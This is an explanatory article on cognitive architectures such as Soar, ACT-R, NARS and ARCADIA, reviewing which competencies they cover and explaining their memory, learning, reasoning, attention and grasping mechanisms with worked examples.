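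There is less evidence for the rest of the row. The survey included only architectures with attention. For motivation, the closest evidence is a model of mood and emotion by Marinier and Laird, which Langley calls a rare exception in a field that has mostly ignored emotion. For metareasoning, Kotseruba and Tsotsos point out that Soar can reuse patterns from its past solutions to save effort on similar problems. Langley agrees that Soar has some metacognitive aspects but says it has no specific structures for recording its mental operations and inspecting them later. Whether Soar should be credited with metareasoning depends on how much of the ability has to be built into the architecture.

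Creativity is the clear gap in Soar's mapping, since Soar is not one of the seven architectures credited with it. SPA, which models the brain with simulated neurons, is credited for a model of the Remote Associates Test, although the reviewers say that the model was mainly about how neurons could represent words. Soar now has a model of the same test, so by the same standard it would also be credited with creativity.

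### Reading a grey cell, and a blank one

A grey cell shows that an architecture covers a competency, but not how well. Kotseruba and Tsotsos say this and discourage readers from using the chart to compare architectures. Among the systems they describe as interacting with people, one robot built on the SASE architecture obeys single vowels that stand for directions of movement, while others follow instructions in sentences. Actuation varies as widely. The survey's definition includes both an agent that moves a simulated arm and RCS, an architecture used in an automated stamp distribution centre for the US Postal Service.

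The chart also doesn't show whether the architecture itself provides the ability. CORTEX controls a robot salesman that understands and answers questions about itself, but it relies on Microsoft's ready-made speech software. FORR took book orders for a public library by telephone, using a speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon University. FORR has the better claim to some of the credit because it made the recogniser more robust, but the two projects would look the same on the chart.

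A row also combines work from many separate programs, and the reviewers warn that there may be no single program with all the abilities in a row.

A blank cell means that the reviewers found no published demonstration of a competency, which does not prove that the architecture lacks it. Soar, ACT-R and ART all have many users outside the groups that developed them, and any of those users might publish a demonstration that fills a cell. A small project with two or three papers has had few such chances. Part of the difference between a full row and a sparse one is probably due to how many people have worked with the architecture.

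Kotseruba and Tsotsos wanted to replace this kind of inference with proper measurement, and recommended combining theoretical analysis, software testing, benchmarks and competitions. Some architectures had already entered competitions for robots or for believable video-game characters. But proposals for testing many abilities together, such as the "Cognitive Decathlon" and the "I-Athlon", had mostly not been carried out.

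### Where the effort went

Kotseruba and Tsotsos give no column totals for the chart, but they describe the overall pattern. Most of the work has gone into action selection, memory, learning and reasoning. Researchers have developed many methods for these and tried them in various combinations, though under restricted conditions. Only a fraction of the architectures have the foundations for creative problem solving, social interaction, understanding language or complex movements such as grasping. None comes close to covering all the abilities in the survey.

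An architecture needed action selection, memory and learning to be included, so the number of grey cells in those columns cannot establish this result by itself. The reviewers' reading of the literature is better evidence. Perception was also required, but they judged its treatment "rather superficial" because so many projects replace vision with a simulation or work in tightly controlled surroundings.

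The applications show the same pattern. More than a third of them replicate psychological experiments, mostly on memory, perception, attention and decision-making. Nearly a quarter are in robotics, where much of the effort has gone into navigation and avoiding obstacles. Very few architectures have been developed outside universities, and RCS accounts for all the industrial applications in robotics.

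Psychological experiments are a narrow basis for judging general ability. The reviewers list several weaknesses: the human data often come from few measurements, modellers have to guess how much the participants already knew, and someone may have to convert the stimuli into a form the program can accept. Different groups have also chosen very few of the same experiments. The main exception is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of discs from one rod to another. At least six architectures have attempted it, though the modellers did not all use the same human data.

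Different kinds of architecture also have different specialities. Emergent architectures, chiefly ART and HTM, account for nearly all the applications in sorting and classifying data. Symbolic architectures are common in planning, reasoning and psychological modelling. A handful of specialised systems dominate human performance modelling, which predicts how people such as helicopter crews or air traffic controllers will cope with a task. Hybrids are spread more evenly across applications. An ability may therefore be well covered across the field but rare within one type of architecture.

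### Why some areas got more work

Most of the 84 projects never aimed to cover the whole list. ARCADIA was built to study attention, CELTS to study emotion, and PRODIGY to solve problems. A researcher modeling how people recall words has no reason to add a gripper. In rows like these, a blank cell usually reflects the project's choice of subject. A blank indicates unfinished work only for the few projects that pursue general intelligence.

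Tradition explains much of the rest, and Langley gives the fullest account of it. The first cognitive architectures were production systems, programs made of condition-action rules. They grew out of theories of human problem solving, combined with the behaviourist idea that a stimulus produces a response, and researchers studied them with puzzles, games and mathematics. These systems suit an agent that has a goal and must decide what to do next. Langley argues that the field has neglected several abilities that do not fit this pattern well.

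One is understanding a series of connected events. In Langley's example, John wants a raise and tells his boss that he knows where she went when she told her husband she was working late. Readers recognise blackmail at once, though the story mentions neither a threat nor the boss's power to grant raises. A traditional architecture could represent all these facts, but its rules apply only when every condition matches, and here several are missing. Readers fill the gaps with plausible assumptions, a process called abduction. Langley thinks architectures may need some form of partial matching to do the same, and mentions Companions, which reasons by analogy with stored cases, as one possible approach.

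Learning has a similar bias. Architectures have been very successful at learning skills and shortcuts, which are combinations of symbols they already have. They have rarely formed new categories and worked out how those categories relate, even though understanding a story depends on this knowledge.

Langley found remarkably little work on creativity, though it seems a natural subject for researchers who study problem solving. He thinks the hard part is reformulating a problem, and cites the mutilated checkerboard, a puzzle that asks whether 31 dominoes can cover a 64-square board with two opposite corners removed. Trying one arrangement after another doesn't help, but thinking about colour makes it obvious that they can't, because each domino covers one black and one white square and the missing corners have the same colour. A program that searches only among ways of placing dominoes will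 not reformulate the problem in terms of colour.

Langley connects the neglect of emotion with the neglect of metacognition. Relief and disappointment arise from comparing what happened with what one wanted and expected, so a system that had them would need access to its own goals and expectations. He adds personality, which he thinks an architecture might represent through settings such as persistence, or through rules that generate and rank goals. A 1999 extension of PRODIGY used such rules, but he knows of nobody who has built on it. He says people will have to try to build these abilities to find out whether they need new architectures or only new knowledge in the existing ones.

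The low count for creativity fits this account, but the map has no columns for story understanding, emotion or personality, so it cannot confirm those parts. Emergent architectures, which do not descend from production systems, have a different record, with strengths in classification and vision. This gives the account some further support.

Langley disagrees with the two reviewers, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, about perception and movement. They list realistic perception among the field's main unsolved problems. He leaves it off his agenda because, he argues, rats, pigeons and cockroaches perceive and move with great sophistication but are not intelligent. His argument shows that such abilities are not enough for intelligence, but not that a human-level system could do without them. A machine meant to do most human jobs, which was the workshop's goal, plainly needs them.

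Time, expense and technical difficulty reinforce both aims and tradition. Assembling even the basic components of an architecture takes years, and major changes become harder as the project ages. The projects in the survey are about 15 years old on average, so early decisions still shape what a group can do. Robots are also expensive and break, while a simulated character is cheaper to develop and lets researchers inspect its internal state at any moment. Grasping is difficult enough that the developers of the ISAC robot experimented with plush toys, which are soft and easier to grasp. Social and creative abilities come even later because they depend on perception, memory, learning and action selection.

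### Later surveys

Some later work aims to measure progress rather than record coverage. *Framework for Assessing AI Systems' Cognitive Architectures* (Rolfe and Haugh, 2018) describes a framework that the Institute for Defense Analyses developed for DARPA, the US military's research agency, and used to analyse architectures that seemed promising for human-level AI. Rolfe and Haugh wrote that no computer system yet had the intelligence of a five-year-old child, a judgement that predates today's large language models.

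The other is a book-length update by the original reviewers, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025). *The Computational Evolution of Cognitive Architectures* follows the field from its early logic-based systems to recent combinations of classic methods with deep learning. It draws on more than 3,000 publications about more than eighty architectures, along with hundreds of other surveys, research papers and opinion pieces. It covers about as many architectures as the 2018 survey but draws on a larger literature. The biggest change is the attention to deep learning, which the earlier survey excluded as a separate line of research. Architecture builders have since begun to use deep learning as a component.

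## Memory, learning, action selection and reasoning in cognitive architectures

In the map's well-covered columns (memory, learning, action selection and reasoning), a grey cell usually corresponds to a real mechanism, but these mechanisms vary widely, and some do much less than the column heading suggests. Soar and ACT-R illustrate most of the main options.

### Four kinds of memory

Most architectures divide knowledge among several memory stores. Working memory holds information relevant to the current task, such as goals and recent perceptions. Procedural memory holds skills, usually as if-then rules. Declarative memory holds facts and experiences, which some architectures split into semantic memory for general facts and episodic memory for particular past events and their circumstances.

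Laird shows how the memory stores work together through an exercise that a Soar agent performs. The agent is told to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when it last saw the sister of the person the new word names. Rules in procedural memory parse each sentence and look up the words in semantic memory. Soar's spatial-visual module rotates the image and recognises "MOM". The agent then searches semantic memory to identify the mother's sister and episodic memory to find their most recent meeting. Working memory carries the result of each step to the next.

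Kotseruba and Tsotsos found some form of working memory in all 84 architectures, though many publications describe it only in a phrase such as "current world state". Designers have no agreed way of reproducing the limits of human working memory. CHREST allows four items and MDB up to 20. EPIC discards items after four to nine seconds, LIDA after tens of seconds. ACT-R's working memory is a fixed set of buffers, each of which can hold one chunk, a small bundle of related facts. Soar sets no limit. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, ACT-R models constantly have to store intermediate results in declarative memory and retrieve them, while Soar makes complex agents easier to build but is less likely to reproduce how people manage their short-term memory.

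The first architectures kept all their long-term knowledge in rules, which Langley calls an awkward way to represent facts. In *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird concluded that an early version of Soar handled procedural knowledge adequately but left significant questions about facts and episodes, mainly because it could learn only by making new rules. Soar later gained semantic and episodic memories, but each agent still has to store facts in semantic memory deliberately. ACT-R, by contrast, automatically saves a chunk whenever a buffer empties.

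### Activation in ACT-R

A large memory needs some way of choosing which fact to retrieve. ACT-R gives every chunk an activation, a number that reflects how likely the chunk is to be useful, and favours the most active chunk that fits the request. The main component is base-level activation:

B = ln(Σ tⱼ^(−d))

Here tⱼ is the time in seconds since the jth use of the chunk, Σ sums over all its past uses, ln is the natural logarithm, and d is the decay rate. Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, gives the usual value of d as 0.5, so each use contributes 1/√tⱼ to the sum. Suppose a system used a fact 1, 10 and 100 seconds ago, and then does not use it for another 1,000 seconds.

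| Past use | Contribution now | Contribution 1,000 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second ago | 1/√1 = 1.000 | 1/√1,001 = 0.032 |
| 10 seconds ago | 1/√10 = 0.316 | 1/√1,010 = 0.031 |
| 100 seconds ago | 1/√100 = 0.100 | 1/√1,100 = 0.030 |
| Sum | 1.416 | 0.093 |
| B = ln(sum) | 0.35 | −2.37 |

At first the latest use supplies 71 per cent of the sum, so recency matters most. After the delay the three uses count almost equally, so the number of uses matters instead. With only the latest use, B would have been 0 at first and −3.45 after the delay, so the two older uses add 0.35 to B at first and 1.08 later. One second after another use, B would be back up to about 0.09.

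Context then adds to the base level. In Laird's example, someone paddling a canoe is more likely to think of a river bank than a financial one. ACT-R sets the strength of an association at roughly the logarithm of how much more often the chunk is needed when the cue is present. If the fact about river banks is needed five times as often when the goal includes a river, the strength is ln 5, or 1.61. Elements of the current goal share a fixed total weight equally. With two elements and a total of 1, each has a weight of 0.5, so the river adds 0.80.

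Retrieval time also depends on activation, as *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (2024) explains. A single activation value therefore predicts both what people recall and how long they take, so experimenters can test the theory against both measures.

Modellers have sometimes changed ACT-R's memory equations to fit human data. Tehranchi, Oury and Ritter built an ACT-R model of people learning a spreadsheet task with 14 subtasks. Without decay, it matched the human learning curve well over the first four trials, but they had to modify the retention equation to get the forgetting right. The decay rate, d, also varies between publications. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) compares a version with constant d to one where practising an already active chunk produces a faster-decaying memory. The second version reproduces the spacing effect, in which people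 remember more when they spread out their practice. *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) uses a d of 0.35 for working memory, so that an unrehearsed item lasts about 18 seconds, similar to classic experiments. A good fit to human data is less impressive if the modeller was free to choose among these versions.

The exact equation also takes a lot of memory and processing because it needs the time of every past use. In *Computationally Efficient Approximation of the Base-Level Learning Equation in ACT-R*, Petrov (2006) proposes an approximation that needs less of both. Activation is nonetheless used well beyond ACT-R. Soar uses it to search its semantic memory, and *Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules of the Cognitive Architecture* (2025) treats a user's past interactions as chunks. *Activation-Guided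 Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) adapts the equation for language models without claiming that they remember as people do.

### From an impasse to a new rule

Soar learns mainly by chunking, which turns the solution to an impasse into a rule and is unrelated to ACT-R's chunks. For example, in the three-block problem, where the goal is to stack A on B on C, Soar reaches an impasse if the program no longer allows a random choice among the six opening moves.

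1. The six proposals tie, and Soar creates a substate, a temporary workspace linked to the original situation.
2. In the substate, the agent tries out moves on an imagined copy of the blocks. It finds that after B onto C, one more move completes the tower, and that the other openings take longer. This requires rules that predict the effect of a move.
3. The agent adds a preference for B onto C to the original state. That breaks the tie, so Soar selects the move and deletes the substate.
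4. Chunking traces the reasoning back from the preference and collects every feature of the original situation that it relied on. Those features become the "if" part of a new rule, and the preference becomes the "then" part.

In effect, the new rule makes Soar prefer a proposal to put the middle block on the bottom one when the goal is a tower of three blocks and all three are clear and on the table. The rule doesn't include colour because the reasoning behind it never used colour. The next time the same situation comes up, Soar makes the right move without reaching an impasse. Soar derived the rule from its existing knowledge about moving blocks, so no programmer had to supply it.

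Errors in an agent's reasoning, such as wrong predictions about moves, carry over into the rules it forms by chunking. The same risk exists in *CogRec*, where Soar turns a language model's advice into a permanent rule, so bad advice could persist after the situation that prompted it. Soar does not chunk choices based on numerical values, because the agent might choose differently next time.

ACT-R has a similar process, production compilation, which merges two rules that fire one after the other. The merged rule starts with a low rating, and ACT-R has to produce it several times before preferring it to the originals, whereas Soar uses a new rule at once. People usually pick up skills gradually, and *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* reports that modeling human skill learning closely in Soar required modifying the architecture to delay the use of new rules.

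Learning rules in this way can make a system slower, which researchers call the utility problem. The system has to check its rules against working memory on every cycle, including rules that don't apply. A rule that saves 100 milliseconds whenever it fires, but fires only once in 1,000 cycles, slows the system overall if checking it adds more than 0.1 milliseconds to each cycle. A few such rules do little harm, but an agent that learns from every impasse may collect thousands.

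Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe two remedies. CELTS restricts what a rule may contain, and Soar can delete learned rules it seldom uses. Deletion is fairly safe, because an agent that still has the underlying knowledge can work the rule out again. Laird reports that creating chunks takes little time compared with the time they save. The problem looks manageable in Soar, which still reacts in real time with millions of rules, though much depends on how efficiently an architecture matches its rules.

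Chunking is one of a family of methods that make a system faster at problems it could already solve, without enabling it to solve new ones. Soar also has no built-in way to learn new perceptual categories or predict how its surroundings will change.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos found 19 architectures with no learning at all, even though their inclusion criteria called for a learning mechanism, so they must have applied that criterion loosely. Some of the 19 do not need to learn. EPIC and APEX, for instance, predict how trained people will perform a task, and a model that kept improving would not suit that purpose. Others were still at an early stage. Nearly half of all the architectures use reinforcement learning, which adjusts choices according to reward. It works with both rules and neural networks, which helps explain its popularity.

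### Three ways to choose a move

Soar can choose its opening move in the block problem by following a preference, by planning or by using learned values.

A preference is quickest because Soar can select B onto C in a single cycle, but the rule that creates the preference must come from a programmer or from earlier learning.

Planning needs no such rule. The agent imagines the results of different moves, as in the substate above, and picks one that leads to the goal. If the goal changes to C on B on A, the same knowledge about moving blocks will produce a new plan. However, planning time grows quickly with the number of moves the agent has to look ahead, and a plan will fail if the agent's model of the world is inaccurate.

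Reinforcement learning needs only practice, without a ready-made preference or a model. Each move has a value, which estimates the reward that will follow, and all values start at 0. Suppose the finished tower earns a reward of 1, each experience moves a value halfway toward its new estimate, and a reward one step further off counts for 90 per cent as much. The first time the agent happens to put B onto C and then A onto B, the value of the second move rises to 0.5. The value of the first move stays at 0, because the second move still had a value of 0 when the agent chose it. On the second success, the first move rises to half of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225, and the second move rises to 0.75. Over repeated attempts, the reward thus raises the values of moves further from the goal. But these values apply only to this tower, so if the goal changes, the agent has to start practising again.

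An agent can combine rules, learned values and planning. In Soar, learned values affect the decision only when other preferences leave it open. Laird points out that a robot can therefore have a rule against collisions from the start and learn the rest by trial and error. Chunking can also turn the result of planning into a rule with an initial value, which later experience adjusts.

Most architectures in the survey mix methods, and only OSCAR and IMPRINT rely on classical planning alone. Robots often have reflexes that bypass deliberation, such as stopping before a collision. The Subsumption architecture ranks simple behaviours in layers, and higher layers override lower ones. According to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, groups of small processes in LIDA compete for a limited workspace, and LIDA broadcasts the winning group's contents to the rest of the system. Emergent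 architectures commonly use a neural version of this competition, in which the strongest signal suppresses the others.

Some systems add emotions or drives to the calculation. In CoJACK, a plan to confront a threat becomes more attractive when simulated morale is high and less attractive when fear is high. These influences fill the map's "motivation" column, but they are often just a few numbers that bias a choice. They are useful for making a game character believable but fall far short of human motivation.

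### Reasoning under scarcity and reasoning like a person

Pei Wang designed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) on the premise that any agent in the real world has to act with incomplete knowledge and limited time. *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021) says that the system must operate in real time, accept new input at any moment, and work with a fixed amount of processing and storage.

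*Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) explains that NARS gives statements degrees of support from evidence, instead of the true or false of a conventional logic with complete knowledge, and treats everything it knows about the world as open to revision. Each statement has a frequency, which is the share of the evidence in its favour, and a confidence, which is w/(w + k), where w is the amount of evidence and k is a constant, often 1. If three people say a shop is closed on Mondays and one says it is open, the statement that it is closed has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. If 15 out of 20 people say it is closed, the frequency is the same, but the confidence rises to 0.95. A larger k makes the system more cautious, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos list it as a simple form of personality.

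NARS also has to select what to process. It keeps its concepts in a prioritised store called a bag, so it can give a provisional answer before considering every possibility. *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (2022) uses NARS to predict risks from the position, speed and direction of vehicles, a task in which an answer is useless if it comes too late.

ACT-R models of reasoning are meant to reach the conclusions that people reach, including mistaken ones. Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe an ACT-R reasoning module that combines strict inference rules with a memory that, like human memory, is incomplete and inconsistent. Experiments have confirmed that its results resemble human reasoning. Researchers fit such a model by adjusting settings such as memory decay and random noise to maximize the probability of the participants' actual answers and response times under the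 model.

The shop example shows how the two can differ. Suppose the three reports of Monday closing came 1,001, 1,010 and 1,100 seconds ago, and the single report of Monday opening came one second ago. NARS can pool all four reports into a frequency of 0.75, whatever their order. A simple ACT-R model retrieves whichever fact is more active. The equation above gives "closed" a base level of −2.37 and "open" a base level of 0, so the model retrieves "open" if we ignore noise and context. That is a poor use of the evidence, but it is a good model of people if they tend to repeat the last thing they heard. Both systems have a grey cell for reasoning despite this difference.

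Much of the continuing work on NARS aims to make the system easier to use. *DriftScript* (2026) presents a programming language for NARS agents that covers eight of the nine levels of NARS's logic, from simple categories to goals and action, but not the ninth, self-monitoring. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) provides a benchmark for translating reasoning problems from ordinary language into NARS's notation. It includes only problems that a working version of NARS answers as expected. This guarantees that each translation runs correctly, but it removes the problems that NARS gets wrong, so a high score is evidence about the translator more than about NARS.

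ART, HTM and several other emergent architectures do not address reasoning, although they behave in complex ways. Simulated neurons can support reasoning, however, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos consider SPA one of the most successful attempts at this.

### Metacognition

About a third of the architectures have some form of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Nearly all of these are symbolic or have a large symbolic part. They typically track their resources, confidence or past solutions, and use this information to change their priorities or methods. FORR, for example, stops learning when its accuracy stops improving.

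Kotseruba and Tsotsos add that the benefits of metacognition have appeared only in limited domains. Metacat solves analogies between strings of letters (if abc becomes abd, what does mrrjjj become?) and can compare its answers and detect when it is repeating itself. SAL compares its perceptions with its expectations while stacking blocks. PRS has used metacognition to play Othello. Few architectures have theory of mind, which the survey also counts as metacognition.

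MIDCA and CLARION use separate modules to monitor ordinary thinking. In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) argue instead for using the same memories and decision cycle for both ordinary thinking and metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. The Common Model is a general description of the human-like mind drawn from several similar architectures, and the proposal comes from developers of Soar, ACT-R and a newer architecture, Sigma. They see metacognition as ordinary reasoning with a different subject, and identify three additions that would give an agent the information this requires. Existing architectures already supply these in part.

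| Addition | Soar | Sigma | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on what each module is doing | Yes, including failures to choose an action | Yes, including failures to choose an action | Yes, except for procedural memory |
| Imagined situations, kept apart from the real one | Yes, in substates | Yes, in substates | No built-in mechanism; programmers use conventions |
| Episodic memory | Separate store | Some functions, in a single declarative memory | Some functions, in a single declarative memory |

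One of their examples is a one-armed robot putting leftovers in a refrigerator. It opens the door, puts one item inside, closes the door, and repeats this for the next item. When its instructor tells it to do better, the robot recalls the episode, notices that it keeps closing the door only to reopen it, imagines the moment again, and suppresses the unnecessary step. Its ordinary learning mechanism saves the correction.

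Laird and colleagues present this as an illustration and report no experiment on the full proposal. Parts of it already exist, as earlier Soar agents have reviewed remembered behaviour and learned a better choice from a single experience. Since the survey, the developers of three major architectures have come to agree on a fairly specific design, but the evidence that metacognition helps across many kinds of task has grown much less. In assessing Soar, Laird rated its metacognition only "partial", because Soar has built-in support for thinking about actions, but agents need extra knowledge to think about anything else, such as what they know.

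### Episodes, scale and transfer

The refrigerator robot depends on episodic memory, which Kotseruba and Tsotsos found to be neglected compared with other kinds of memory. Most architectures with episodic memory save time-stamped snapshots of the system's state. Soar takes a snapshot at the end of every decision. To recall an event, an agent supplies a partial description, and Soar finds the best match, favouring recent episodes. The agent can then step forward or backward from that episode. Soar saves space by recording only what changed between snapshots, but old episodes still take longer to retrieve as the collection grows.

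Soar's snapshots also omit the substates where the agent plans and deals with impasses, covering only the main state, and this gap matters for metacognition. An agent can recall that it put B onto C but not the alternatives it imagined first. Episodic memory therefore only partly answers Langley's complaint that Soar keeps no record of its mental operations.

Other architectures have done less to develop episodic memory. ACT-R can attach times to individual facts, but it does not automatically save everything in its buffers at a given moment. *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024) reports that Companions also has no general mechanism for storing episodes automatically, and that programmers have to arrange for it to store the ones that matter in each domain. *Xapagy* (2011) is an exception, an architecture for stories that relies almost entirely on episodic memory.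 *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) repeats a 2004 judgement that architectures have rarely considered episodic memory, which is out of date for Soar but still largely fair for the others.

Snapshot memories suit agents that run for short periods. According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, early estimates put human long-term memory at around 100,000 concepts, and later ones may be orders of magnitude higher, yet few projects had tried to maintain a store of even the smaller size. But SPA has represented more than 100,000 concepts with simulated neurons, and Laird reports Soar memories with tens of millions of items. Episodes accumulate quickly, however, and an agent that makes a decision every 50 milliseconds produces about 1.7 million a day. Some Soar agents have run for 30 days without interruption, which would produce 52 million episodes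 at that rate, and a year would produce about 630 million. Nobody has shown that a snapshot memory stays useful over a period that long.

Transfer between tasks has improved least. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that most architectures could not accumulate knowledge across tasks. Researchers usually made a new model for each task, or supplied new settings or a new knowledge base. SPA was a rare exception, with one model that performed eight unrelated tasks. Rosie, a Soar agent, reuses its knowledge of language and tasks when it learns something new, but Laird says that agents without such knowledge do not simply learn new tasks from scratch. *CogRec* and *NL2GenSym* get rules or advice from a language model, which reduces the work of preparing an agent for each new task. This is not the same as transfer, in which learning one task makes an agent better at another.

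## Perception, movement, language, social ability and creativity in cognitive architectures

An architecture can plan and reason about blocks that a programmer has described in symbols. Fewer architectures can see the blocks, pick them up or discuss them with a person, and these abilities are usually narrow.

### The senses

Kotseruba and Tsotsos write that almost half of the 84 architectures in their survey have no vision, but their diagram of visual processing lists only 25 without it, plus nine whose publications describe vision too briefly to analyse. Another 16 have only simulated vision, and 34 have processed real images, mostly from robots' cameras.

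Vision is much easier in simulation than with a camera. A program that starts from a camera image has to find edges, colours and movement, group them into regions, and work out which regions are objects, what they are and how they are arranged. Simulations usually skip all but the last of these stages. In a simulated blocks world, the agent receives each block's colour, label and position as symbols. Realistic graphics make little difference. Pogamut and CoJACK control characters in three-dimensional scenes, but the characters also receive their information as symbols, and the pictures are mainly for human viewers.

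Robots with real cameras have often solved only the part of vision that their task requires. A planetary rover running on ATLANTIS crossed rocky ground outdoors by building a height map from a pair of images to find obstacles, which is a narrower problem than recognising objects. Most systems that do recognise objects can handle only a few categories. The one exception was Leabra, which can distinguish dozens with a vision system modelled on the brain's object-recognition pathway. In 2018 Kotseruba and Tsotsos were surprised that so few architectures used deep learning for vision, given its success elsewhere. Their 2025 book describes how architecture builders have since begun to adopt it.

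Most projects handle hearing with ready-made speech recognition and do not model the sense itself. ART is one of the few exceptions, and one of its networks models how a listener separates one voice from the others in a crowded room. *An Initial Description of Capabilities and Constraints for a Computational Auditory System* (2022) sets out what an "artificial ear" for cognitive architectures would need. Touch is often limited to a bumper that stops a robot when it hits something. Only three architectures (GLAIR, DAC and PRS) have a sense of smell, and only one has taste, which it simulates by measuring how well an object conducts electricity.

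Nearly half of the architectures have more than two senses, but a single program usually combines only two, such as vision and hearing. Designers also tend to build each sense as a separate module. In people, the senses affect one another. In the McGurk effect, for example, seeing a speaker's lips changes the sound a listener hears. Kotseruba and Tsotsos knew of no one who had used a cognitive architecture to study such effects.

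### How ARCADIA selects what to process

A camera delivers far more information than a system can examine in detail, so the system needs an attention mechanism to choose what to process. This mechanism may select one thing, for instance by turning a camera towards it. It may also narrow the search, as when the social robot Kismet gives extra weight to skin-coloured regions while looking for people. Only a few architectures suppress irrelevant information.

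Many attention mechanisms in cognitive architectures are side effects of other design decisions. Kotseruba and Tsotsos count a limited field of view as a form of attention, and nearly every robot has one because its camera cannot see in all directions. This helps explain why so many architectures met the survey's requirement for an attention mechanism even though the reviewers found that the field had largely overlooked visual attention.

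ARCADIA, from the US Naval Research Laboratory, is one of the few architectures designed around attention. Its developers tested it on inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something obvious while concentrating on something else. In a study by Hyman and colleagues, a clown rode a unicycle through a courtyard, and 25 per cent of the people talking on mobile phones noticed him, compared with more than half of the others.

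Bridewell and Bello (2016), in *Inattentional Blindness in a Coupled Perceptual–Cognitive System*, modelled a simpler laboratory experiment devised by Arien Mack and Irvin Rock. A cross appears on a screen for 200 milliseconds, and participants report which of its two lines is longer. On the third trial, a black square appears beside the cross without warning. About a quarter of the participants failed to see it. Almost everyone saw it on the ninth trial, when they were told to ignore the cross and report anything else.

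ARCADIA works in cycles, each with a single focus of attention:

1. The system sends the current focus to all its components, which run in parallel.
2. Each component reads the camera or a shared store of information and posts its results.
3. A selector uses a list of priorities to choose one of the posted results as the next focus. The shared store then empties and refills, so a result disappears unless a memory component keeps it.

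One component divides the image into regions that might be objects, and another calculates which parts of the image stand out. Neither needs attention. When a region becomes the focus of attention, a third component binds its features into a description of an object. That description must then become the focus before it can enter visual short-term memory, which holds up to four objects. Storing an object therefore takes two cycles of attention. The line task also takes two, one for the comparison and one for memorising the result.

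Bridewell and Bello fed the model one video frame every 25 milliseconds, so the cross was visible for eight cycles. In the first cycle, the model is still processing the dot at the centre of the screen. The next six cycles go as follows.

| Condition | Cycles 2–3 | Cycles 4–5 | Cycles 6–7 | Square stored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for objects only | Square | Cross | Square | Yes |
| Comparing lines and looking for other objects | Square | Cross | Line task | Yes |
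| Comparing lines, suppression ends quickly | Cross | Line task | Square | Yes |
| Comparing lines, suppression ends slowly | Cross | Line task | Cross | No |

In the last two conditions, a component suppresses everything outside the centre of the screen, based on the expectation that the cross will appear there and nothing else will matter. The model has enough time to process both objects and finish the task. It misses the square only if the suppression continues after the task is done. Bridewell and Bello say that lifting the suppression may take hundreds of milliseconds, by which time the cross and square have gone.

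This is a precise account of how someone can miss an object that the early stages of vision have already registered. But the modellers chose whether suppression ended quickly or slowly, so the model does not predict that a quarter of people will miss the square. They also left out the first two trials, in which participants presumably learn to expect only a cross. The scenes contain very few objects, and none move.

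Bridewell and Bello suggest that similar blindness will affect any system that can control its focus, since attending to one thing means ignoring others. If so, a robot concentrating on a task would miss some events, though designers could reduce how many by choosing when to lift suppression. Bridewell and Bello's *Incremental Object Perception in an Attention-Driven Cognitive Architecture* (2015) had already used ARCADIA to model change blindness, a related human failure in which people overlook a large change in a scene.

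Later research has moved beyond such simple displays. Bello (2023) describes an attention-based system that extracts events from video of agents interacting and later recalls them to judge who is to blame for a bad outcome. Belledonne and Yildirim (2026), in *The gorilla in the machine*, propose a new computational explanation of inattentional blindness, though not as part of a cognitive architecture. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) applies the idea to current AI models that leave out safety-critical information when instructed to do another task.

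### Reaching and grasping

Many architectures can move an arm to a chosen point, but far fewer can reliably pick up what is there. Reaching is largely a matter of geometry. Take a flat arm with two 30-centimetre segments. If the shoulder angle is *a* and the elbow bends by *b*, the hand is at

x = 30 cos *a* + 30 cos(*a* + *b*), y = 30 sin *a* + 30 sin(*a* + *b*).

With *a* at 0° and *b* at 90°, the hand is 30 centimetres forward and 30 to the side. To reach a given point, the program solves these equations for the angles. Where the equations are hard to write down, as for the soft arm of the robot ISAC, the system can learn the relationship. Several architectures do this through "motor babbling", in which the robot makes random movements, records where its hand ends up, and uses these records to choose later movements.

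To grasp an object after this calculation, the robot also has to decide where to place its fingers, which way to turn its wrist and how hard to squeeze. These choices depend on the gripper as well as the object's shape, weight and surface. A mistake of a centimetre may not matter while the hand is moving through the air, but it can knock a cup over on contact. ISAC's plush toys were easier to grasp because they give way under a badly placed finger. Later robots could adjust to harder objects, which was a real advance, but only over a small range of objects. One controlled by DIARC, a robotic architecture, grasped objects with handles on the top or the side, and the child-sized iCub adapted its grip to boxes, a ruler and cans of different sizes.

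Researchers also simplified what the robot had to see. SASE and ADAPT both used red balls, which a robot can find by looking for a patch of red if nothing else in the room is red. Some Soar projects used printed barcodes, which identify objects without the robot having to recognise their shapes. These shortcuts make sense when the experiment is about something else, such as learning from instructions, but a successful demonstration may then be little evidence of how well the robot would work in an ordinary kitchen. The settings are more realistic when the goal is to find the object. For example, a robot running on CoSy located a book on a cluttered shelf.

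Some early robots both searched for objects and handled them. One controlled by 3T collected rubbish and one controlled by Subsumption collected drinks cans, both using simple vision to find their targets in unfamiliar surroundings. More recent projects have tended to study searching and handling separately. Scheutz, Harris and Schermerhorn describe a similar split between fields in *Systematic Integration of Cognitive and Robotic Architectures*, with cognitive architecture research aiming at complete agents while robotics turned to doing simple tasks robustly in the real world.

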